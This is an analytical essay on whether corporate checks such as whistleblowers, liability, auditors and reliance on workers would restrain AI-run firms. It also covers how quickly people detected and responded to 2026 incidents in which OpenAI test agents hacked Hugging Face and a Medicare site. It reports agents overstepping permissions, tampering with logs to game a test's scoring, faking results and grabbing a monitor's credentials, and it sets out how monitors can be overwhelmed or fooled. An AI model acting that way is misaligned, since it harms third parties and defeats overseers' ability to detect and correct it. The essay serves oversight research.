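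Tobacco companies had human staff, rivals, regulators, customers and executives whom a court could punish, but these checks took nearly half a century to have some effect, and millions of people died in the meantime. Employees who would never have poisoned their colleagues helped to sell cigarettes, probably because the harm was slow, fell mostly on strangers and was easy to deny in any one case. They would still have objected to being turned into paperclips, as in Arbital's example. People inside an organisation are a much better protection against harm that would reach them and their families than against harm to others. Their absence is therefore more worrying in the case of a superintelligence, because human extinction is the sort of harm they would be most likely to refuse to cause. However, people who work for nuclear-armed governments have accepted some risk of a catastrophe that would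 include them.

### Staff who refuse, resign or report

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They searched about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. For example, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing the Enron fraud, rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

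| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | Yes |
| Financial analysts | 14% | No |
| Journalists | 13% | No |
| Industry regulators | 13% | No |
| Auditors | 10% | No |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | No |
| Shareholders | 3% | No |
| Law firms | 3% | No |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the table leaves out some sources, such as short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall. The figure for employees may be too low, because Dyck and colleagues can't rule out that an employee secretly tipped off some of the journalists and others who got the credit.

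Employees matter because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas an outsider has to look for it. But they have good reasons to keep quiet. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the employee said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Many said they wouldn't do it again. Money helps. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government 15% to 30% of what it recovers, and in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

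The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers a different crime, fraud by people against their own employers. It draws on 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, and 55% of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of the cases. The typical fraud had lasted a year. The members chose which cases to submit, so these figures may not hold for fraud in general, but both studies suggest that staff are an important check, though not the main one.

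A whistleblower doesn't have to be human. An AI system could refuse an illegal order or report it to a regulator, and developers might train it to do so more reliably than people do, since it has no mortgage to pay. The trouble is that copies of one system may all make the same choice. Suppose that n employees know about a fraud and each independently has a probability p of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is

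1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a hundred people know about a company's wrongdoing and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If the hundred are copies of an AI system that all decide alike, the chance is still 2%. Real cases lie in between, because colleagues influence one another, as they presumably did in tobacco companies, and copies that see different information may react differently. But a company with 10,000 AI staff might have far fewer independent potential whistleblowers than its size suggests.

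The same problem affects the practice of dividing a job between people. Companies often have one employee order goods and another approve the payment, so that neither can steal alone. This fails if the two collude. In ACFE's cases, the median loss was $55,000 when one person committed the fraud and $324,000 when three or more did. If copies of one AI system both ordered the goods and approved the payment, the job might not really be divided. Using systems from different developers would help if they didn't share weaknesses.

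A company could also keep a few people to watch over its AI staff. But they would be less likely to come across evidence of wrongdoing, because they would no longer be doing the work in which human employees find it. They would be more like auditors than colleagues, and auditors revealed only 10% of the frauds in the table.

### Executives who can go to prison

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders, so an executive may see it as somebody else's problem. Prison is different. In a simple model of deterrence, a selfish person who would gain G from a crime, has a probability q of being caught and would then suffer a penalty worth F commits it only if

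G > qF

If the chance of being caught is one in three, the penalty has to be worth more than three times the gain.

In practice, personal punishment is less common than the law suggests. Directors' insurance doesn't protect executives if a court finds the company guilty of securities fraud, so they have a strong reason to settle before a verdict. In the study of 216 alleged frauds, none of the shareholders' lawsuits reached a verdict, and the companies almost never admitted wrongdoing. Some executives, such as Enron's Jeffrey Skilling, did go to prison after separate criminal trials.

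This check needs a human, but companies may be able to operate without one. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) describes law professor Shawn Bayern's proposed method for putting an algorithm in charge of an American limited liability company. Someone sets up the company as its only member, signs an agreement that it will do whatever the algorithm decides, and then withdraws, leaving the company to continue with no members. A court might reject this arrangement, but Argentina's planned "non-human corporations" could achieve much the same result openly.

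Lynn LoPucki, another law professor whom Yampolskiy quotes, argues that such a company would be hard to deter. If the people running a company plan something illegal, the government can threaten them with prison, and their friends and relatives can pressure them. A company run by an algorithm risks only the resources it puts into the plan. It could also copy itself, since in some places anyone can form a company in about an hour for as little as $70. If it had copies in three countries and a court closed one, the other two would remain intact.

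But the company would still need a bank, a supplier of computing power and probably some human customers, and governments can punish any of them for dealing with it. Legislators could also hold the developer or owner liable for what the algorithm did, which would give the owner a good reason to test the system carefully or not use it. Liability would help less once the system was running if the owner could no longer understand or stop it, because harsher punishment wouldn't enable the owner to do either.

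### Rivals, regulators, owners and customers

Outsiders revealed most of the frauds in the table, so a company without human staff would still face some checks. Governments can also make outsiders more effective. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, new standards gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues found that the share of frauds revealed by auditors then rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's share from 5% to 10%. But they found no evidence that new legal protection for employees who reported fraud had any effect.

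Outside checks on a company depend more on whether the people watching it can keep up than on who works there. Keeping up is easier when both sides think at the same speed. An auditor can catch a forged invoice because she knows what a real one looks like and can call the supplier. Human fraudsters tried to hide their fraud in 89% of ACFE's cases, most often by creating false documents. A much more capable system might produce years of consistent accounts, emails and delivery records, and pose as the supplier when the auditor calls.

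Auditors could use AI too, and automated checks already seem to help. ACFE reports that frauds detected by automated monitoring had typically lasted seven months, compared with 12 months for those revealed by a tip, though monitoring may simply catch a different sort of fraud. This still suggests that AI companies could reasonably give independent auditors AI tools nearly as good as the systems they are checking. The plan fails if the only tools good enough are copies of the system under suspicion.

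Competition can keep a company in check. If a bakery sells stale bread, another can take its customers. But competition also puts a company at a disadvantage if it takes precautions that customers don't notice. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose business to those that let AI systems decide. Rivals of equal ability could therefore stop one AI company from dominating the others while pushing all of them to remove people from decision-making.

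Shareholders can sell their shares or replace the directors, but they revealed only 3% of the frauds. Customers can go elsewhere, and they provided 21% of the tips in ACFE's cases. Neither group needs a human inside the company, but both need some idea of what it is doing. Customers also need money, which most of them earn by working.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the most important check on economies and governments is their dependence on people, which is easy to overlook because people have never lived without it. These institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because they need people to function. A government that wants tax revenue, for example, needs a population healthy and educated enough to work, whether or not its leaders are kind.

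Their simplest example is a cup of coffee. A customer can reliably buy one because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay for it because she earns a living too. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century around 60% of the economy's income has gone to workers, so the economy is largely people making things for other people. If AI systems did the work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

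This could happen without any AI system planning a takeover. A company replaces its staff because its rivals have done so and its costs are too high. Young people stop training for jobs that they expect to disappear, which makes replacing people even more attractive. Strikes become less effective, and companies that profit from the change spend some of their profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think these effects would reinforce one another, so that people couldn't rely on the government to protect their place in the economy, or on the economy to protect their influence over the government.

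People might become richer for a while. If their spending doubled while the economy grew fiftyfold, that spending would fall from 70% of the economy to less than 3%. They would live better but have little influence over what the economy produced. In a worse version, AI companies would outbid people for land and energy until many people couldn't afford necessities.

This argument implies that a corporation's past behavior may offer little reassurance about how it would act once AI systems replaced its employees. Suppose a shipping company replaced its 5,000 employees with AI systems but kept its name, directors and legal duties. It would be the same company in law, but no crew could refuse to sail an unsafe ship, no engineer would tell a newspaper about oil dumped at sea, and no strike could stop it.

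Being needed may protect people less than Kulveit and colleagues believe. Plantation owners in the American South depended heavily on enslaved workers, yet treated them terribly and gave them almost no say in anything. The owners' need for labour gave them a reason to keep people alive and working, but also a reason to keep them from leaving. People can also have influence without working. Pensioners in many democracies do very well because they vote and own property. Norway has remained democratic despite its oil wealth, though it was a democracy long before it found oil, and Norwegians still staff its government, police and army. These examples suggest that some people can keep their rights for a time after they stop being economically useful, but they don't show what would happen if hardly anyone were useful.

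Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out conflict. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but ignore feedback that would slow it down, such as protest movements and new laws. He also points out that people act on their expectations, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People's fear of losing their place to AI could therefore cause a political upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before AI can replace them.

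The objection is a good reason to doubt that people would become irrelevant without a fight. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, but mainly answer that companies and governments would have growing incentives and power to resist them. Jedlička argues that conflict is likely, not that people would win it. People would probably have a better chance early on, because a general strike works only while employers need workers.

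### Hiring someone more capable than yourself

Economists have a theory of what happens when one person, the principal, hires another, the agent, who has different interests and knows things the principal doesn't. For example, a homeowner can't easily tell whether a plumber spent three hours fixing a leak or only one. The plumber can therefore charge for hours he didn't work, and economists call this kind of gain an agency rent.

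In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson used this theory to argue against the fear that people would lose everything to AI systems working for them. He saw nothing in the theory to suggest that the losses become enormous as agents get smarter. His example was a rich or royal twelve-year-old who has to hire people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubted that the child would do worse if the candidates were more capable.

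A standard model shows why he could be right. A manager's project succeeds with probability w if the manager works hard and s if the manager slacks. Hard work costs the manager c in effort. The owner can see only whether the project succeeds, so she pays a bonus for success, and the manager can't afford to pay anything after a failure. The smallest bonus that makes hard work worthwhile is c/(w − s). On average, it leaves the manager with a rent, after allowing for the effort, of

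R = cs / (w − s)

Suppose that the effort is worth £10,000 to the manager.

| Manager | Success if working | Success if slacking | Bonus needed | Average rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 40% | £25,000 | £10,000 |
| More capable when working | 95% | 40% | £18,200 | £7,300 |
| Capable enough to coast | 90% | 70% | £50,000 | £35,000 |

A manager's greater ability can reduce or increase the owner's losses, depending on whether it makes hard work or slacking more productive. In either case, the owner can refuse to hire a manager whose bonus would exceed what the project is worth, which limits what she can lose.

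But the limit exists because the model allows the manager only two choices, to work or to slack. The manager can't forge the results, move the company's money abroad or persuade the owner to sign the company over. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) and found very little about agents who are much more capable than the principals who hire them. The agent usually has one piece of private information, such as how hard it worked, and the principal understands everything else. They also noted that small changes in a model's assumptions can greatly change its results, that most models assume a court will enforce the contract, and that the agents work for pay. An AI system might not want wages, in which case withholding them wouldn't influence it.

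The theory therefore neither refutes nor supports the fear of catastrophe. ACFE's report has some real evidence on powerful agents. The median fraud by an ordinary employee cost $50,000 and lasted eight months, compared with $475,000 and 23 months for an owner or executive. The difference probably reflects access and authority more than intelligence, because executives can override the controls that catch other people. An AI system that ran a company would have the same access.

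People regularly hire surgeons, lawyers and fund managers who know far more than they do, and they mostly gain from it, which supports Hanson's view. But they rely on more than the contract. A patient who doubts one surgeon can ask another who is just as skilled, and either surgeon could lose their licence. Hanson's child monarch would also be in a much weaker position if all the capable advisers in the kingdom were copies of one person. The theory can't replace these other checks, because how much a principal can lose depends on whether they still work.

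### Could an AI treat the law as binding?

Companies are legal persons, so they can own property, sign contracts and be defendants in court. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the law professor Chesterman (2026) thinks that states could give AI systems the same status to hold them responsible, but shouldn't at present. A company is a group of people, and a court can ultimately trace its decisions to some of them, but an AI system's decisions may be unclear even to the people who built it.

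Chesterman also worries that if an AI were a legal person, its makers would use it to avoid liability. If a self-driving car with that status ran someone over, the manufacturer could say that the car should pay, and the car might own nothing. Courts already face a similar problem when people use companies to avoid their debts, and in cases of fraud the courts sometimes make the owners pay. Chesterman would rather keep people responsible by making AI systems traceable, requiring their makers to oversee them, and having someone set money aside for the harm they might do. Whoever was legally responsible, compulsory insurance would partly solve the problem of a car that owns nothing, but it wouldn't help if the harm were too large for any insurer to cover.

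For more advanced systems, he sets out several options. States could reserve legal personality for humans and their institutions, or make it a crime to build machines that copy themselves. They could also let AI systems act for people in limited areas such as trading, but never in their own name, or agree on common rules through an international charter. He recognises that a superintelligence might make all of this irrelevant, because licences, lawsuits and penalties work only if a state is strong enough to enforce them.

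Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, examines possible penalties for an AI system. A court could order someone to switch it off, modify it, confiscate its assets or ban it from certain activities. Kolt sees three difficulties. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them business. It may become impossible to switch off a system more capable than people. Even if people could carry out a penalty, the threat of it might not deter the system, whose motives may be quite unlike those of a person or a company. In the model of deterrence, F is the harm that the penalty does to the offender, and nobody knows how to work it out for an AI system. Confiscating money would matter to a system that needed money for its goal, but deletion might not deter a system that expected a copy of itself to finish the job.

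The alternative comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that fear of punishment couldn't fully explain why people obey the law. Many people take what he called an internal point of view, using the law as a standard for judging their own and other people's conduct. A driver with this attitude stops at a red light even on an empty road. Something similar may help explain why most large companies don't commit securities fraud in an average year, although two thirds of such frauds go uncaught. It could also be that fraud often doesn't pay, or that a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to deter companies.

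An AI system with this attitude would obey the law even when nobody was watching, and Kolt thinks it might also respect the purpose of a law rather than just its wording. He quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI system all the world's laws and financial information and telling it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier expects it to find loopholes, including some that people would never notice. Punishment can't prevent this, because exploiting a loophole isn't illegal.

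Nobody yet knows how to reliably build an AI that respects the law, or how to distinguish it from one that obeys only when it expects to be checked. AI systems often find shortcuts that score well on a test without doing what the test was meant to measure, and this could also happen with a test of respect for the law. Human lawbreakers also pretend to be honest, but many people in a company may know better, and some of them eventually talk.

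An AI system that treated the law as binding would be only as safe as the law itself, and AI may soon help write the law. Kolt mentions a Brazilian city that used AI to draft legislation in 2023 and the United Arab Emirates' plans to do so nationally. The document Anthropic wrote to guide Claude's behaviour lists several Claude models among its authors. Companies have always lobbied over the laws that govern them, but they have had to persuade human legislators. If AI systems drafted the laws, advised the legislators and ran the companies, a system could obey every law and still have played a large part in deciding what the laws were.

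## Could people notice an AI's actions and respond in time?

Whether or not an AI system respects the law, people can correct it only if they find out in time what it has done. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's servers and into an Australian government website. The organisations involved have since published much of the timeline of who knew what, so these cases provide some evidence about how quickly people notice and respond. The agents were far from superintelligent, and many of the delays had ordinary causes.

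### Five steps and a deadline

Suppose that the AI system managing a factory saves money by letting untreated waste into a river. Before anyone can stop it, somebody has to see that the river has changed, recognise the change as harmful and trace it to the factory. Somebody with authority then has to decide what to do, and somebody has to do it. People respond in time only if

t(see) + t(recognise) + t(trace) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

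where each t is the time one step takes and T is the time from the system's first harmful action until the damage becomes irreversible. If the fish die after 20 days and nobody tests the water until the nineteenth, an excellent laboratory and a decisive minister won't save them.

People can meet this condition by shortening the delays or lengthening T. Backups lengthen T because a company that has them can restore deleted files weeks later. Similarly, American law makes companies wait, usually 30 days, before completing a large merger so that regulators can review it first.

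It also helps that the steps don't have to happen in this order. When American share prices collapsed within minutes on 6 May 2010, an automatic rule at a Chicago exchange stopped trading in one important contract for five seconds, and its price soon began to recover. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. The exchange could act before anyone understood the problem because an unnecessary five-second pause does little harm.

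Corporations usually give people plenty of time to respond, because a company that wants to do something new has to hold meetings, sign contracts and hire staff. Governments are slow too, but they are often fast enough to deal with a corporation, which is also made of people. This isn't always sufficient. Tobacco companies moved slowly, and it still took decades to hold them to account. An AI system that thought much faster than people would shorten the time they have to respond to any harm that depends mainly on thinking, while their response would take as long as ever. It would shorten that time much less for a harm that required building a factory first.

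People might never notice some harms, such as those caused by the loopholes that Schneier expects AI systems to find. Using a loophole breaks no written rule, so there is no violation to detect. Suppose an AI system found a kind of profit that three countries' tax rules, in combination, left untaxed. Each tax office would receive a correct form. After some years, officials might see that revenue had fallen, but they would have many other possible explanations. Human tax lawyers already look for such gaps, but a government can hire people who think as they do. If nobody understood the rules well enough to see what the AI system was doing, t(see) would have no upper limit, and completing the other steps quickly wouldn't help.

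### Nine days in July

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents for hacking ability, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

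The main break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, a weekend and the following Monday. Hugging Face noticed it first, with the help of AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to separate real security signals from daily noise, and that several of these signals together revealed the attack. The company contained the damage and told the public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

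OpenAI didn't know either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July, an alert flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials they had found while investigating. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents. By then, nine days had passed since the agents entered Hugging Face's servers.

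When OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, it said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That seems fair for what the agents did inside OpenAI, but it leaves out how the company learned about the rest. After Hugging Face shut them out, the agents turned to OpenAI's own internal systems on 13 July and continued there for almost another week. A victim can protect itself without knowing who is attacking, but only the organisation running the agents can easily switch them off, so tracing an attack to its source can matter even after the victim is safe.

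A hypothetical agent that thought 50 times as fast as a person could do about 15 months of thinking in those nine days. It would probably spend some of that time waiting for other computers, but people would still be responding to its first plans while it worked on much later ones.

OpenAI could have noticed far earlier. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent sending messages and agents using the internet, neither of which the company had allowed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to the agents but decided the test didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the damage and the tests resumed, but the people leading the repair didn't know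 what the other team had seen in May.

Two weeks before the attack, people at OpenAI had already seen something unusual and found its source. They didn't recognise how serious it was, partly because the people who each knew something about it hadn't pooled their information. A fast alarm alone would not have fixed this.

### An email to a public inbox

On 18 June, another OpenAI agent researching spending on medicine opened files without permission on a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw any patient's records. Nobody in Australia noticed, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

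OpenAI discovered the incident in August, when it reviewed billions of earlier runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The dates in the table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

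| Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has a record of the incident (12 August) | 55 days after the agent opened the files |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare (10 September) | 29 days |
| The agency's security team sees the email (11 September) | About 36 hours |
| The team confirms that the website has a weakness (15 September) | 4 days |
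| The prime minister's office finds out (about 19 September) | 4 days |

OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day, and a weekend added to the delay. These delays on the Australian side are embarrassing but fairly short. Most of the time passed before OpenAI knew what had happened, and most of the rest passed after it knew but before it told anyone in the government. The company has said it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

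An organisation can also notice an incident and not tell anyone outside, which leaves outsiders no better able to respond than if it had gone unnoticed. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

For now, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose an AI incident, but Australia wants to change this. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it ordered after the Medicare incident. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes plans for a new regulator that could test AI models and punish companies, with some protection from penalties for companies that report promptly. Several news outlets wrote that reporting would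 become compulsory, but the review only recommended that the government "consider" this, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring companies to report incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports.

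A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days, but not the 55 days before OpenAI knew. It might even discourage companies from checking their old records, since they would have to report what they found. A law would therefore work better if it also required companies to monitor their agents.

Monitoring seems to help. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that he said this enabled OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one case, but a fall from twelve weeks to two days suggests much of the original delay was avoidable.

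### Careless people and clumsy agents

Human hackers have benefited from similar delays. In 2022, criminals stole data on around 9.7 million current and former customers of Medibank, Australia's largest health insurer. OAIC's *Medibank data breach*, a timeline from the country's privacy regulator, alleges that security software raised alerts that staff didn't properly follow up. The thieves were copying data from about 25 August, but the security team didn't start handling a serious alert until 11 October, nearly seven weeks later. OpenAI took much less time to trace the Hugging Face attack.

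The cases of 2026 are therefore good evidence that present AI systems can take serious unauthorised actions for days or weeks while the people responsible for them are careless, but not that careful people would have been too slow. For example, OpenAI had already built AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on the tests that led to the attack.

These agents made themselves easy to find, so this case also doesn't show that careful people could keep up with a superintelligence. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed. The agents also crashed a service that OpenAI's staff used and left a written record of much of their reasoning. A more capable system could make fewer mistakes, and it might falsify the records that investigators rely on. *Brief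 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that these agents already tried to tamper with logs, though they did so to fool the test's scoring.

In both cases, people had time to respond mainly because the agents had such limited goals. An agent looking for test answers or health statistics has no reason to do irreversible damage, though copying private files can't be undone. If the agents had been trying to destroy Hugging Face's data, T might have been only hours. According to Willison, they took control of several of the company's computer clusters less than 13 hours after gaining their first foothold.

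These are also only the incidents that somebody found. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that studies what AI systems can do, has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers faked results, escaped from tests or acted against their users' intentions. Nobody knows how many others went undetected, because no event like the collapse of Arthur Andersen has forced AI companies to show their records to new reviewers.

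Some companies looked again after the attack on Hugging Face, and within weeks Anthropic and Meta announced that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. An Anthropic manager later told the Australian committee that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found nothing similar on Australian websites. That is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on a company's search of its own records.

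### More than anyone can read

Even a careful overseer can't read everything that a large number of agents write. After the attack, OpenAI let three investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research study its agents' behaviour. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If all three had spent eight hours a day reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files, they would have had about seven seconds for each. OpenAI had also asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so the investigation didn't cover the warnings in May and June.

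OpenAI's own search covered billions of runs. A person who looked at one run every second without sleeping would need more than 30 years to get through one billion. Software therefore has to do nearly all of the reading, and people can look only at what it selects.

People may not be able to keep up even with the actions a monitor flags. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, one of which is dangerous. A monitor catches the dangerous task but also flags one harmless task in a thousand. Staff then receive about a thousand alerts a day, of which one is real. If each alert takes half an hour to investigate, the company needs more than 60 people investigating alerts full-time. After a month, most of them would reasonably expect the next alert to be false, and they might dismiss the real one, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

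The company could make the monitor less sensitive. With one false alarm per 100,000 tasks, there would be only about ten alerts a day, and two people could easily investigate them all. But a less sensitive monitor will probably miss more of the dangerous tasks, especially if an agent has learned to make them look ordinary. Hiring more reviewers is expensive but possible, so the gap is a difference of degree as long as reviewers can understand the alerts. It becomes a difference in kind if a person needs more time to understand an alert than the harm takes to happen, because hiring more reviewers doesn't shorten that time.

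### AI systems that watch other AI systems

An AI monitor can think as fast as the agents it watches and read everything they write. The AI agents Hugging Face used to study the attack's record of more than 17,000 events did in hours what would usually have taken days. OpenAI says that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the attacking agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

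That claim comes with hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring to recognise the kinds of behaviour that occurred in the attack. Such monitors may still miss new kinds of behaviour. A message to the security team also wouldn't have guaranteed a response, since staff had received an alert in June and let the test continue. But even a few hours' warning from the monitors would have been better than finding out from the victim.

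AI monitors supply the speed that people lack, but people then have to trust the monitors. A weaker system that people have used for years and understand fairly well may miss what it can't follow. A stronger one is more likely to detect a clever deception, but it may be as hard to trust as the agents it watches, especially if it is a copy of them. Auditors who could keep up with a company only by using its own AI would have the same problem.

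OpenAI describes one July agent that had doubts about doing something it recognised as unauthorised, but dropped them when another agent told it to go ahead. A monitor that reads other agents' messages might be persuaded too. According to Axios, the agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. Nothing in these reports suggests that they used the credentials to stop the tool from detecting their actions, but a company can't rely on a monitor that the agents it watches can change.

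Some agents refused to take part because they thought the attack was wrong, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. But OpenAI's staff learned of the attack from a security alert and from Hugging Face, so evidently no one who could have stopped it heard about the refusals. Agents that object would be more useful if they had an easy way to tell a person and training that encouraged them to do so.

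Monitoring a model's reasoning also works only if the model writes down its real reasons in a form the monitor can understand. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If this continues, monitors will have to rely more on agents' actions, and their warnings may come later, because an agent usually plans an action before taking it.

Defenders' AI systems may also fail to help them. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, including Anthropic's, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. The company then switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. The delay was apparently short, but it is better to discover such a problem in a practice exercise than during an attack.

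People don't have to trust a monitor as much if its powers are limited. A monitor that can only pause an agent and call a person does little harm beyond the interruption if it is wrong or dishonest, whereas one that can change or command other agents could do a great deal. Limiting its powers doesn't help if the monitor stays silent when it should raise an alarm. Companies can test for that by staging misbehaviour and checking whether the monitor reports it, but a sufficiently capable monitor might recognise the test. Using several monitors from different developers, along with simple programs that follow fixed rules, would make it less likely that they all stay silent.

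The same choice arises outside AI companies. Kolt expects AI agents to help enforce the law, and thinks their superhuman abilities could both strengthen and weaken legal institutions. A tax office with its own AI system might well find the loophole in the three countries' rules before losing much revenue. Officials would then have to decide whether to believe the system about a loophole that none of them had seen.

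### Pausing

OpenAI has started to let people act before they understand a problem, as the Chicago exchange did. Under its new procedure, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The procedure rightly requires a reason to let the activity continue, whereas in June staff could let the test run because nothing had convinced them that it was dangerous. But an agent that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 hours' worth of human thinking in half an hour. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically.

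Larger pauses have happened too. After the July attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards, and it admits that this set back its research significantly. In late August, it was slowly restarting some of this work under stricter controls, while other work waited for further upgrades. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI was also delaying the release of Astra, then its next model, while it reconsidered its safety practices.

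These responses suggest that a company can stop despite competition. The first of the larger pauses came only after agents had attacked Hugging Face. The delay to Astra came at a better time, because the public didn't have the model yet. A company can't take back copies of a model once people have downloaded them.

Governments will find it harder to act this quickly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a technology chief at Google, who wrote that legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing". The Medicare incident happened in June 2026, and Australia plans to legislate in 2027. Its home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its first use in an attack had shrunk from about two and a half years to about ten hours. If that is even roughly right, a parliament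 can't respond to each new danger as it appears, but it can decide in advance who can order a pause and what should trigger one.

People also need to be able to carry out a pause. OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on computers it controlled and, as far as anyone knows, the agents did nothing to prevent it. Pausing would be much harder if the agents had copied themselves to computers elsewhere, or if a hospital or an electricity network couldn't work for a week without them. People might then notice the danger, understand it and agree on what to do, but have no safe way to do it.
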